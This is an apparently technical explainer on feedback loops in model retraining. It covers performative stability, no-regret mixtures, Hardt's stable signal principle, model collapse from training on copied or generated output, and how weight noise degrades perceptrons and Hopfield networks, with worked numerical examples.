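Retraining on only the latest batch can fail this test. In the cutoff example, the model alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong every time, with a squared error of 1. A constant 1/2 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same responses, so the regret stays at 0.75 per round. If the developer trains on all past responses instead, each new θ is their average. Starting from 0, the models are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half the responses are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed model would have done noticeably better, and the mixture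 of these models is approximately stable even though no single model is.

Farina and Perdomo prove that this happens for any no-regret method and any distribution map, including one with jumps. No-regret methods keep their guarantee even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the response, so it also covers users who react to the model. The guarantee applies to the responses the developer collected. Fresh responses to the same models would differ from these only by chance, and the differences average out to zero. An equal mixture of the models from *T* rounds therefore falls short of exact stability by at most the regret divided by *T*, on average.

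If the loss is strongly convex and each round trains on all past data, the shortfall after *T* rounds is at most proportional to (1 + ln *T*)/*T*. For gradient descent on a loss that is merely convex, the bound is proportional to 1/√*T*, so shrinking it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

The no-regret result also helps when several companies influence the same users, as competing navigation apps do. Earlier convergence results required the squares of the companies' individual limits to add up to less than 1, so they would not cover four companies with limits of 0.5 each. The no-regret result does not have this requirement.

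Using the mixture means continuing to deploy old models at random. For example, a school system that predicts which students will drop out would randomly choose a model for each student, who would respond to that model's prediction. The mixture is stable if, averaged over all the students, the school system has no reason to replace it with any one model. Even then, individual models may be inaccurate, the newest model may still be changing, and the students may be no better off.

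Retraining can also settle after what most people would call a runaway loop. If users respond with *y* = 1 + 1.1θ and the developer caps θ at 100, retraining raises θ to the cap. The model is stable there because no permitted value fits the responses better.

Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4, so the guarantee does not carry over to neural networks in general. For well-behaved losses in weaker loops, where εβ/γ is at most 1, they show that averaging the weights in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a stable model. Their method for finding such mixtures also needs far fewer deployments.

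### The stable signal principle

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes an assumption about the responses instead. Part of what the model predicts, such as the intrinsic quality of a video, does not depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. In the basic case, the average response to an item is

α × signal + ρ × prediction

where α is the strength of the signal. Training minimises squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction, a penalty that discourages large predictions. The next prediction is then the average response divided by 1 + δ, and retraining converges if ρ lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The developer chooses δ, so a large enough penalty can control a loop of any strength.

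Suppose that, based on quality alone, viewers would watch video A for three minutes and video B for one. The platform displays videos more prominently when it predicts longer viewing, and the added prominence increases viewing by 1.5 minutes for every minute predicted. The first model ranks the two videos in the wrong order, predicting 0 minutes for A and 8 for B.

| Round | No penalty: A | No penalty: B | δ = 1: A | δ = 1: B |
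|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 20.5 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 31.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 48.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Long run | No limit | No limit | 6 | 2 |

Without the penalty, the predictions grow without limit and B always stays ahead. With it, each round shrinks the initial error to three quarters of its previous size and adds the same contribution from quality. Nothing renews the error, so it fades, and the ranking is correct from the fourth round. The predicted times are still wrong, since people watch for 12 and 4 minutes when the model predicts 6 and 2. Hardt concludes that the ranking survives, but not the absolute values.

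If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the predictions then align with the signal for any positive ρ, unless they start exactly opposite to it. A measure of the misalignment is multiplied by at most ρ/(α + ρ) each round. If clicks depend 90 per cent on display ranking and 10 per cent on quality, this factor is 0.9, and cutting the misalignment to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds. With 99 per cent display ranking and 1 per cent quality, it could take up to 230 rounds.

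These results assume unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit the average response to every item, and that every kind of item keeps appearing in the data. Some common situations violate these assumptions. For example, a recommender that stops showing a video gets no new responses to it, so selection can make the principle fail even if influence does not.

The ranking is also safe only if the loop is equally strong for every item. Suppose that A's display has no effect on viewing, while each minute predicted for B adds 0.9 minutes of viewing. Without a penalty, A settles at 3 minutes and B at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the worse video ranks higher. The stable signal is whatever the model does not influence, which might be quality but could equally be the appeal of a misleading thumbnail.

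Hardt applies the same idea to language models that train on a mix of human text and their own output. If each training set is 10 per cent fresh human text and 90 per cent output from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in seven rounds. The gap still closes if the human share falls towards zero, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity.

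If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds the same blend each round, the gap shrinks much more slowly, and each halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds as the one before. Keeping old data can steady a loop that alternates, as in the cutoff example, but it makes a self-reinforcing loop slower to correct.

### Judging the drift of a given system

Without the distribution map, developers can seldom calculate εβ/γ. They can often learn more from the models they have already deployed.

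1. **Look for cutoffs.** If people or software act when a prediction crosses a threshold, responses may jump. Check whether successive versions alternate, and do not rely on the formulas below if they do.

2. **Estimate the loop strength from three successive versions.** Run all three on the same fixed inputs. In the simplest case, divide the second change in the predictions by the first. The street's estimates of $320,000, $314,000 and $309,800 give 4,200/6,000 = 0.7. For many inputs, Hardt multiplies the two changes for each input, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared first changes. If training penalises large predictions, the result is ρ/(1 + δ), which is the number that decides whether the loop converges.

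3. **Check whether noise or outside events could explain the result.** Suppose an unusual first batch puts the street's second estimate at $316,000 instead of $314,000. Even if the next batch is perfectly average, the third estimate is $311,200. The ratio is then 4,800/4,000 = 1.2, which wrongly suggests a growing error. Use large batches and repeat the calculation over several rounds. A change in the market between rounds can distort the ratio in the same way.

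4. **Look at different groups of inputs separately.** Suppose that predictions for one group change by 10 and then by 5, while those for another change by 1 and then by 1.2. The combined estimate is 0.51, which hides the second group's growth.

5. **Estimate how far the model still has to go.** If ρ is between 0 and 1 and there is no penalty, the remaining distance is the latest change times ρ/(1 − ρ). After the street's first retraining, this is $6,000 × 0.7/0.3 = $14,000. At ρ = 0.99 the remaining distance is 99 times the latest change, so small updates alone do not show that a loop has nearly settled. If the estimate is 1 or more, or too uncertain to exclude 1, the developer should not leave the loop to run unattended.

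6. **Compare the destination with independent data.** The same three versions predict where the street's estimate will settle: (314,000 − 0.7 × 320,000)/0.3 = $300,000. Sellers who never saw an estimate also average $300,000, so this loop is heading to the right place. If they averaged $250,000, retraining would converge just as smoothly to an estimate that was $50,000 too high.

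## Calculating how random error in responses spreads through the weights

When users just repeat what a model tells them, the loop strength ρ is 1 and random error accumulates from round to round. Physicists and statisticians have worked out this limiting case in detail, nearly always for a model trained directly on its own output. Their results also apply to users who copy, because a copied answer is the same training example whether a person or a program supplies it.

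Suppose people ask a chatbot whether a certain film is worth seeing. It says yes with probability *p* and otherwise says no. In each round, *M* = 100 users each ask the question and repeat the answer they get in a review, and the developer sets the next *p* to the share of positive reviews. If *p* is 0.5, the number of positive reviews typically differs from 50 by about 5. If 56 are positive, *p* becomes 0.56, and the share in the next round varies around 0.56, with no tendency to return to 0.5.

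*p* must stay between 0 and 1, whereas the estimate of a house price can drift without limit. If all 100 reviews in a round are positive by chance, *p* becomes 1. The chatbot then never says no, so nobody can repeat a no, and *p* stays at 1 permanently. It can get stuck at 0 in the same way.

### How fast the answers lose their variety

The variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*). It is 0.25 when yes and no are equally likely and zero when the chatbot always says the same thing, so it is a convenient measure of variety. The next share of positive reviews has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*. Its square therefore averages *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*M*, and the expected variety in the next round is

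*p* − *p*² − *p*(1 − *p*)/*M* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*M*)

With 100 reviews a round, the loop loses 1 per cent of its remaining variety each round, averaged over many imaginary copies of the loop. On average, about 37 per cent is left after 100 rounds and 5 per cent after 300. By round 300, only about 7 per cent of the copies that started at 0.5 still give both answers, and the rest have reached 0 or 1.

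The chance of ending at all-yes equals the starting share. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves this by adding up the probabilities of every possible next round. A shorter argument is that the average of *p* over all the copies never changes, because the errors in each round average to zero. Every copy ends at 0 or 1, so if the average starts at 0.7, 70 per cent of the copies must end at 1. The other 30 per cent of chatbots end up telling everyone to avoid a film that they originally recommended to most people.

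The number of reviews affects only how long this takes. Starting from 0.5, a standard approximation gives an average of 139 rounds with 100 reviews a round, and 1.4 million rounds with a million reviews a round, which would take about 115,000 years of monthly retraining. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes each refit as a step of a random walk whose length depends on the sample size. If the number of reviews started at 100 and doubled every round, the steps would shrink so quickly that the loop would lose only about 2 per cent of its variety, however long it ran.

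Rare answers are much more likely to be lost. An answer that the chatbot gives once in every *M* conversations has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next *M* reviews, whether *M* is a hundred or a million, and if it is absent, the chatbot never gives it again.

### Model collapse and its history

This loss of rare outputs was the main finding of Shumailov, Gal and colleagues (2024), whose paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* made the term "model collapse" widely known. They found that indiscriminate training on generated content made the tails of the original distribution disappear in language models and two other kinds of generative model, and they described the damage as irreversible. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, trace the worry back to generative adversarial networks, earlier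 image generators that could get stuck producing only a few kinds of picture.

The mathematics dates from around 1930, when Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright developed a model of a population in which each generation is a random sample of the one before, drawn with replacement. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out the correspondence with training a model on its own output. A gene variant corresponds to a word, and a variant dying out corresponds to a word dropping out of the training text. Geneticists call the random changes "genetic drift", which is confusing here because they correspond to diffusion. Fixation, when only one variant remains, corresponds to a chatbot always saying yes.

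### Why the loop ends at an extreme

Jangjoo and colleagues extend the argument from yes/no answers to a broad class of models called exponential families. (The journal version, by Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026.) In an exponential family, the probability of an output *s* has the form

*P*(*s*) = exp(θ₁φ₁(*s*) + θ₂φ₂(*s*) + …)/*Z*

Each φ is a quantity calculated from the output, each θ is the weight on it, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The normal and Poisson distributions belong to this class. The film chatbot has a single φ, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its weight is the log-odds, θ = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This weight is 0 when yes and no are equally likely, and its size grows without limit as either answer approaches certainty.

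The φs are called sufficient statistics because their averages contain everything in the data that matters for fitting the weights. For example, the number of positive reviews is enough to fit *p*, and their order makes no difference.

The argument for collapse has four steps.

1. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, chooses the weights that make the observed data most probable. In an exponential family, these are the weights at which the model's expected value of each φ equals its average in the data. With 56 positive reviews in 100, the fitted *p* is 0.56.
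2. Users copy the fitted model, so the average of φ in the next batch is expected to equal its average in the present one. A sequence with this property is a martingale. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is another example, because the expected amount after the next bet is the amount the gambler has now.
3. If φ has a largest possible value and its average reaches that value, every output must have had it. The next average can't be higher, and it can't be lower either without making the expected value too low. The extreme is therefore an absorbing state, which the loop can enter but not leave. The smallest value is absorbing for the same reason.
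4. A bounded martingale has to converge. It can't converge to a value at which each new batch still brings random error, so it must end where the error is zero.

For a single φ with no other absorbing states, the chance of ending at the upper extreme is the distance from the lower extreme to the starting average, divided by the distance between the two extremes. In the film example, this chance equals the starting *p*.

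Jangjoo and colleagues work through the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. It consists of *N* spins that each point up or down. A single spin behaves like the film chatbot, with up meaning yes. If many spins share one weight and don't influence each other, the loop ends with all of them up or all of them down.

Adding a second weight, for how strongly the spins tend to align, allows *N* + 1 end states, one for each possible number of up spins. The quantities that correspond to the weights become fixed, but the outputs can still vary. For example, under this model a chatbot that answers ten yes/no questions at once could end up always giving exactly five yeses, in any of 252 arrangements.

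In a third case, the random energy model, every possible output has its own weight. Any output missing from one batch then never appears again, and the loop ends up producing only one output. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the first batch.

### From separate rounds to a continuous process

To work out how the loop reaches its end point, Jangjoo and colleagues treat the many small steps as continuous movement, which is a good approximation when *M* is large.

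The size of the steps depends on the Fisher information, *J*. In an exponential family, *J* is the variance of φ under the current model, or the covariance matrix if there are several φs. For the film chatbot, it is *p*(1 − *p*). In one round of fitting, the change in the average of φ has variance *J*/*M*, but the change in the weights has variance *J*⁻¹/*M*, where *J*⁻¹ is the inverse of *J*.

As the answers become more uniform, they therefore change less from round to round, while the weight behind them changes more. With 10,000 reviews a round and *p* = 0.5, a typical round moves *p* by 0.005 and the log-odds by 0.02. At *p* = 0.99, it moves *p* by only 0.001 but the log-odds by 0.1.

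If time τ is measured in units of *M* rounds, the movement of *p* obeys a stochastic differential equation, which gives the change over a very short time as a predictable part plus a random part. When all the reviews are copies, there is no predictable part:

d*p* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) d*W*

Here d*W* is a random increment with mean zero and variance equal to the short time d*τ*. The noise disappears at 0 and 1, so the loop can stop there. The corresponding equation for the weights does have a small drift away from even odds, because log-odds are a curved function of *p*.

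Now suppose that *m* of the reviews in each round come from viewers who never consulted the chatbot, and that a share *q* of such viewers like the film. Their reviews are independent data. They pull *p* towards *q*:

d*p* = *m*(*q* − *p*) d*τ* + √(*p*(1 − *p*)) d*W*

This equation describes one random path, and the Fokker–Planck equation describes how *p* is distributed across all such paths. If a developer ran a million copies of the loop and drew a histogram of *p* after each round, the Fokker–Planck equation would predict how the histogram changes. The pull moves probability towards *q*, while the noise spreads it out. When the two flows cancel everywhere, the histogram stops changing, and its shape is called the stationary distribution.

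For the film chatbot, the flows cancel when

*m*(*q* − *p*)*P* = ½ × the slope of *p*(1 − *p*)*P*

where *P* is the height of the histogram at *p*. The solution is proportional to *p* to the power 2*mq* − 1, times 1 − *p* to the power 2*m*(1 − *q*) − 1. Statisticians call this a Beta distribution. If independent viewers are evenly split, so that *q* = ½, it is Beta(*m*, *m*).

The general result of Jangjoo and colleagues covers any number of weights and also allows for a prior, written *p*₀, which is a preference for some weights over others that the developer sets before seeing the data. The stationary distribution of the weights is proportional to

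*p*₀(θ)²ᵘ × exp(−2*m* × *D*_KL(*q*‖θ))

The number *u* is 1 if the developer uses the prior and 0 otherwise. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities match the independent data and is zero for a perfect match. With *q* = ½, a chatbot at *p* = 0.9 has a divergence of 0.51, so the formula makes its log-odds 0.36 times as likely as even odds if *m* is 1, and about 0.00004 times as likely if *m* is 10.

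### How much a few independent answers help

The stationary distribution does not depend on *M*, the number of copied reviews. This matches the claim in King's College London's press release about the paper, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that one outside data point prevents collapse even if there is infinitely more machine-generated data. The claim is true for the film chatbot, but the resulting estimate is useless.

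| Independent reviews per round | Long-run behaviour of *p* | Standard deviation of *p* | Independent reviews that would be equally precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always 0 or always 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.289 | 3 |
| 10 | Usually between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.109 | 21 |
| 50 | Usually between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.050 | 101 |

These figures assume that *q* is ½, the loop starts at 0.5, and *M* is much larger than *m*. With only 100 copies a round, the standard deviation is slightly higher, at 0.112 for 10 independent reviews and 0.055 for 50.

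With one independent review per round, *p* is as likely to be between 0 and 0.1 as between 0.45 and 0.55. A developer who assumed a million reviews were independent would calculate a standard error of 0.0005, but the actual error is more than 500 times as large.

The last column follows from the variance of Beta(*m*, *m*), which is 1/(4(2*m* + 1)), the same as the variance of an average of 2*m* + 1 independent reviews. The loop does slightly better than the latest *m* reviews alone because the copies preserve some information from earlier reviews, but they preserve it poorly. If the developer had stored the single independent review from each round separately, 100 rounds would have given a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.289.

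*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. With 100 copies and one independent review, the variance is about 34 times what 101 independent reviews would give. The loop has therefore collapsed by this definition, even though it never gets stuck.

Minority opinions need even more independent data. If 5 per cent of independent viewers like the film and one independent viewer reviews it each round, *p* is below 1 per cent about 69 per cent of the time. With ten independent reviews a round, this falls to 17 per cent.

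Recovery can also be extremely slow. The expected gap between *p* and *q* shrinks by a factor of *M*/(*M* + *m*) per round. With a million copies and one independent review, halving the gap takes about 693,000 rounds. The stationary distribution is therefore a poor guide to such a loop over any period a developer would care about, and the starting error matters far more.

A prior also prevents collapse. Suppose the developer adds one imaginary positive review and one imaginary negative review each time they fit the model. With no independent reviews, the stationary distribution is Beta(2, 2), which is centred on 0.5 even if 90 per cent of viewers would like the film. Jangjoo and colleagues conclude that maximum likelihood amplifies chance patterns in the initial data, while a prior emphasises whatever bias the algorithm already has.

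Not every prior prevents collapse. Jangjoo and colleagues show this with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of complaints a company receives in a day. If every count in a batch is zero, the fitted average is zero and the model generates only zeros from then on. Their prior favours low averages, with a strength λ. Without independent data, the loop can still end at zero, whatever the value of λ.

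One independent count per round does prevent that. The average then follows a process that economists use to model interest rates. Its stationary distribution is a Gamma distribution, and simulations with 200 generated counts per round closely matched it. If the true average is 4 and there is no prior, the fitted average varies around 4 with a standard deviation of 1.4. With λ = 1, the standard deviation falls to 0.7, but the fitted average varies around 2.

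Independent data may reach a model through other models. Wu and colleagues find that when several models train on each other's output, whether a model collapses depends on whether it takes in data from models that receive nothing, directly or indirectly, from a stable source, which can be natural data or an older model that no longer changes. People who repeat a rival chatbot's answers would therefore help little if that chatbot were also learning from copies of itself.

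### When the copies are slightly distorted

All these results require the copies to be right on average. Marchi and colleagues examine what happens when the copies are wrong on average because of temperature, a setting that many models use to make their output more or less random. A temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the film chatbot has learned *p* = 0.6, it says yes 69 per cent of the time at *T* = 0.5 and 55 per cent at *T* = 2.

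In their model, the developer adds each new output to the dataset and never discards anything, including the original data. At *T* = 1, each addition is a smaller share of the dataset than the one before, so the total random movement is limited. If the developer started with 50 positive and 50 negative reviews and added copies one at a time forever, *p* would settle at a random value typically 0.05 from its starting value. *When Models Don’t Collapse* (2025) studies maximum likelihood in the same kind of growing dataset, and Wu and colleagues list it among the results showing that mixing real and generated data can mitigate collapse.

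At any temperature other than 1, the model eventually loses the information in the original data, even though those data are kept, because generated data swamp them. Below 1, most outputs become very rare, and if the model fits its data perfectly, a single output nearly always takes over. Above 1, some outputs may vanish while the rest become equally likely, so a language model would produce random words. Marchi and colleagues compare *T* = 1 to a system balanced so finely that any small persistent disturbance can destabilise it.

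They also say that a limited amount of external data in each round does not help when a temperature distorts the answers. Without that distortion, a single independent review is enough because it has to balance only the random error, and both its pull and the error's variance are proportional to 1/*M*. A temperature, however, changes the answers by a fixed proportion, no matter how many copies there are.

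In the film chatbot example, suppose the developer uses only the latest reviews and the temperature is 0.9. Close to *p* = 0.5, the temperature multiplies any imbalance by 1/0.9, about 1.11, while adding *m* independent reviews to *M* copies multiplies it by *M*/(*M* + *m*). The product is the loop strength ρ, which must be below 1 for the imbalance to shrink. This takes at least 12 independent reviews for every 100 copies, or 111,112 for every million. With only one per 100 copies, *p* is not trapped at exactly 0 or 1, but it tends to stay near 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

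Users can distort the copies too. If each user asked the chatbot three times and reported the majority answer, a small imbalance around 0.5 would grow by half in every round. The developer would then need more than 50 independent reviews for every 100 copies to stop this growth. None of these papers measured how users copy, so experiments are needed to determine whether real people behave more like *T* = 0.9 or *T* = 1.1.

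### Collapse without a particular family of models

Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar (2026), in *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon*, make the argument without choosing an exponential family. The state of their process is the model's whole probability distribution. In each round, the developer draws *N* examples, each with probability *a* from the original distribution and otherwise from the current model, and fits a new model to them. The main assumption is a more general form of the same martingale property. Averaged over the random draws, the new model equals the current one.

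If *a* is 0, the process is a Markov chain with absorbing states, meaning that the next model depends only on the present one and that the chain cannot leave a model that always produces the same output. The process ends at one of these models, chosen at random, and if it were repeated many times, the final outputs would have the original distribution. This result comes from Borkar's earlier paper, *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025).

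Variation also disappears when a model learns how long its replies should be, rather than how to answer a yes/no question. Suppose its replies start with an average length of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and in each round it fits a normal distribution to the lengths of its own replies. The expected variance shrinks by a fraction 1/*M* per round, just as *p*(1 − *p*) did, while the average drifts randomly. Eventually every reply has the same length, typically about 50 words away from 200.

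If *a* is above 0, Borkar describes the result as degeneration instead of collapse. The outputs still follow the original distribution on average, but each round's model is a noisy version of it, with more noise when *a* is small. The developer fixes the proportion of original data, not the number of examples, so with *a* = 0.01, a batch of 100 contains about one original example and a batch of 10,000 contains about 100. Larger batches therefore have a benefit that they lack when the number of independent responses is fixed.

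Athreya and colleagues use this to explain memorisation, in which an image generator in training produces nearly the same picture for long stretches. They suggest that the generator begins to collapse, but slower changes in other weights keep interrupting the collapse. They acknowledge that their account is idealised. The martingale assumption holds exactly if each new model only reproduces the examples in its batch, but a neural network adds errors of its own.

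### Large neural networks

The continuous equations need the inverse of the Fisher information. In a large network, many different settings of the weights can produce identical outputs, so they fit any data equally well. The Fisher information then has no inverse, and the formula for the noise cannot be used. Jangjoo and colleagues leave such models to later work. They did find similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and according to King's College London they hope to test larger networks.

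Over-parametrised models, which have more weights than training examples, can also collapse when the responses contain no random error. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) finds that this collapse can be exponentially fast in regression models. For example, suppose a linear model has 1,000 weights and trains each round on 500 fresh examples, labelled without error by the previous version. Many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and a common method chooses the smallest. If the inputs point in random directions, each round leaves about half of the total squared size of the weights, so about a thousandth is left after ten rounds. This is drift, since the weights move predictably towards zero.

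Other networks collapse more slowly than the theory predicts. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with the Wright–Fisher model and finds that they differ from it by a consistent, measurable bias. The paper's two sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen, which preserved variety for longer, but some of that variety was spurious. A chatbot that behaved this way would keep producing unusual answers after users had stopped repeating them, and would also produce some that no user had ever given.

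## Working out how much accuracy perturbed weights lose

The variance of the weights measures how far a model has drifted, but not how many of its answers are now wrong. Statistical physicists have calculated the error rate for simple networks with random errors in their weights. They were modelling noisy synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and imperfect teachers, so applying their formulas to a feedback loop with users puts them to a different use. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2025) explains that physicists work out typical behaviour, whereas classical learning theory mostly deals with the worst case.

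### The teacher–student perceptron

A perceptron is a simple neural network that gives yes/no answers. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. For example, a perceptron might decide whether to recommend a video based on thousands of features, such as its length and subject.

The teacher–student setup has two perceptrons. The teacher has the correct weights, so its output defines the right answer for every input. The student has the learned weights. The overlap *R* is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Their lengths don't matter, because a perceptron's output is the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs, and doubling every weight doesn't change that sign.

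To get from the overlap to an error rate, picture the flat plane that contains both vectors. Each perceptron splits this plane into a yes half and a no half, along a line perpendicular to its own vector. If the vectors are 18 degrees apart, so are the dividing lines, and the perceptrons disagree in two opposite wedges of 18 degrees each. Together the wedges cover 36 of the 360 degrees. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the student is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In general,

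error = arccos(*R*)/π

where arccos(*R*) is the angle in radians.

Now suppose the student's weights are the correct weights plus a random error that is isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Let *s* be the length of this error relative to the length of the correct weights. When there are many weights, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to any given one. With a million weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001. The correct weights and the error therefore form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with lengths 1 and *s*, and the student's weights are the long side. This gives

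*R* = 1/√(1 + *s*²) and error = arctan(*s*)/π

For small *s*, the error is roughly *s*/π. As *s* grows without limit, the error approaches 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

### Weight noise in a loop

Suppose users partly conform, and each weight follows the one-number model. If the noise is isotropic with a relative size of 0.1 per round, and the model starts with the correct weights, the formulas give these results:

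| ρ | When | Relative size of the error, *s* | Overlap, *R* | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any round | 0.100 | 0.995 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | Long run | 0.115 | 0.993 | 3.7% |
| 0.9 | Long run | 0.229 | 0.975 | 7.2% |
| 1 | After 25 rounds | 0.5 | 0.894 | 15% |
| 1 | After 100 rounds | 1 | 0.707 | 25% |
| 1 | After 10,000 rounds | 10 | 0.100 | 47% |

Most wrong answers occur on inputs whose correct total is close to zero. Suppose the correct totals have a standard deviation of 1 across inputs. In the long run at ρ = 0.9, an input with a correct total of 0.1 gets the wrong answer about a third of the time, compared with less than once in 100,000 for an input with a correct total of 1. An overall error of 7.2 per cent can therefore mask a much higher error rate in borderline cases, such as loan applicants near a cutoff.

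If outputs instead add to users' own tendencies equally for every feature, the stable weights at ρ = 0.9 point in the right direction but are ten times too long. The noise is the same size as before, so it is 0.023 relative to these longer weights, and 0.7 per cent of answers are wrong. The loop is therefore very accurate for yes-or-no answers, although it was badly biased for predicting viewing hours. This resembles Hardt's result about rankings.

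A developer may hardly notice the lost accuracy if the responses used for testing are noisy too. Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, considers a teacher that adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each total before answering. The student then disagrees with a fraction arccos(*R*/√(1 + σ²))/π of the teacher's answers. If σ is 0.5, even a student with perfect weights disagrees with 14.8 per cent of the answers. The weight noise from ρ = 0.9 raises this to 16.3 per cent. The measured error therefore rises by only 1.5 percentage points when the true error rises from zero to 7.2 per cent.

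### Noisy weights in an associative memory

A perceptron loses accuracy gradually, but a network that stores memories can fail suddenly. The best-known network of this kind is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982. It has *N* units, each with a value of +1 or −1, and a weight, called a coupling, for every pair of units. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, describes how to program the couplings so that the network settles close to chosen patterns. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, it can restore the original. The weights stay fixed while the units change.

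The Hebb rule is the usual way to set the couplings. For each stored pattern, it adds 1 to the coupling between two units if they have the same value in that pattern and subtracts 1 if they differ. To recall a pattern, each unit multiplies the other units' values by its couplings to them, adds the results and takes the sign of the total.

Agliari and De Marzo (2020), in *Tolerance versus synaptic noise in dense associative memories*, use a signal-to-noise test to check whether a stored pattern survives. They set the units to the pattern and check whether each unit's total input has the same sign as its value. The signal is the pattern's own contribution to this total, about *N* in the right direction. The other patterns add random interference with a standard deviation of about √(*KN*), where *N* is the number of units and *K* is the number of stored patterns. The ratio of signal to interference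 is about √(*N*/*K*). With 1,000 units and 50 patterns, the ratio is 4.5 and each unit has about a 4 in a million chance of being wrong.

Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, extended this calculation to couplings that deviate from the Hebb rule. They add a random number to each coupling and then multiply the result by another random number. They also damage the starting pattern by flipping each unit with probability δ. For pairwise couplings, the expected overlap with the original pattern after one update is approximately

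*m* = erf[(1 − 2δ) × √(*Nc*/(2(*K* + *v*)))]

Here *v* is the mean square of the added noise, and *c* is the square of the multiplying noise's mean, divided by that noise's mean square. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The share of wrong units is (1 − *m*)/2.

Noise added to the weights therefore lowers accuracy as much as storing *v* more patterns would. Noise that multiplies the weights reduces the network's capacity, the number of patterns it can store at a given accuracy, by the factor *c*. The table applies these results to a network of about 1,000 units storing 50 patterns, starting with 20 per cent of the units wrong.

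| Change to the couplings | Capacity left | Wrong units after one update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.4% |
| Delete 10% at random | 90% | 0.5% |
| Reverse the sign of 10% at random | 64% | 1.6% |
| Clip: keep the signs but make all sizes equal | 64% | 1.6% |
| Add noise as large as the couplings themselves | 50% | 2.9% |

Reversing a coupling is worse than deleting it, because a reversed coupling pushes the unit the wrong way. Clipping keeps only the sign of each coupling, but the network still retains 2/π of its capacity, or about 64 per cent. The 50 per cent figure for added noise assumes that the noise grows with the number of patterns.

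Suppose each retraining round in a feedback loop adds independent noise with a mean square of 1 to every coupling. Each round then does as much damage as storing one more random pattern. If ρ is 1, 2.9 per cent of the units are wrong after 50 rounds, as in the last row. If ρ is 0.9, the noise levels off at the equivalent of about five extra patterns, and only 0.5 per cent of the units are wrong.

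However, accuracy after one update can be misleading. Bhattacharjee and Martin cite work by Amit and colleagues, who found that recall breaks down abruptly when the number of patterns reaches about 0.138*N*. At that point, the one-update formula gives only 0.4 per cent wrong units when the network starts from a perfect pattern. But those errors disturb other units in the next update, and above the threshold they spread instead of being corrected. Noise in the couplings lowers the threshold. Agliari and De Marzo report a calculation by Haim Sompolinsky in which the threshold falls to zero when the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.8√*N* on the scale used here. In a network of 1,000 units with ρ = 1, noise would reach this level after about 640 rounds, and the network would then fail to recall even a few patterns.

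### Redundancy and corrupted data

Modern Hopfield networks, also called dense associative memories, couple units in groups of *n* instead of pairs. Bhattacharjee and Martin find that their capacity grows as *N* to the power *n* − 1, and that all the kinds of noise in the table can leave this growth rate unchanged. Added noise has little effect until its mean square approaches *N* to the power *n* − 1. For 1,000 units, the typical size of the noise at that point is about 32 with pairs and 1,000 with groups of three. Groups of three also need many more couplings, about 166 million instead of half a million.

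Simulations of small networks agreed well with the formulas. In one test with 20 units in groups of three, Bhattacharjee and Martin deleted 10 per cent of the couplings and added noise with a standard deviation of 10. The overlap was only about 0.6 even with very few patterns, so about a fifth of the units were wrong.

Agliari and De Marzo had already shown that the benefit of redundancy depends on where the noise enters. With groups of four and as many patterns as units, the network can tolerate noise in the stored couplings that grows in proportion to *N*, and noise in the learning process that grows as √*N*. But noise in the patterns the network is given must stay below a fixed limit, however large the network or the groups.

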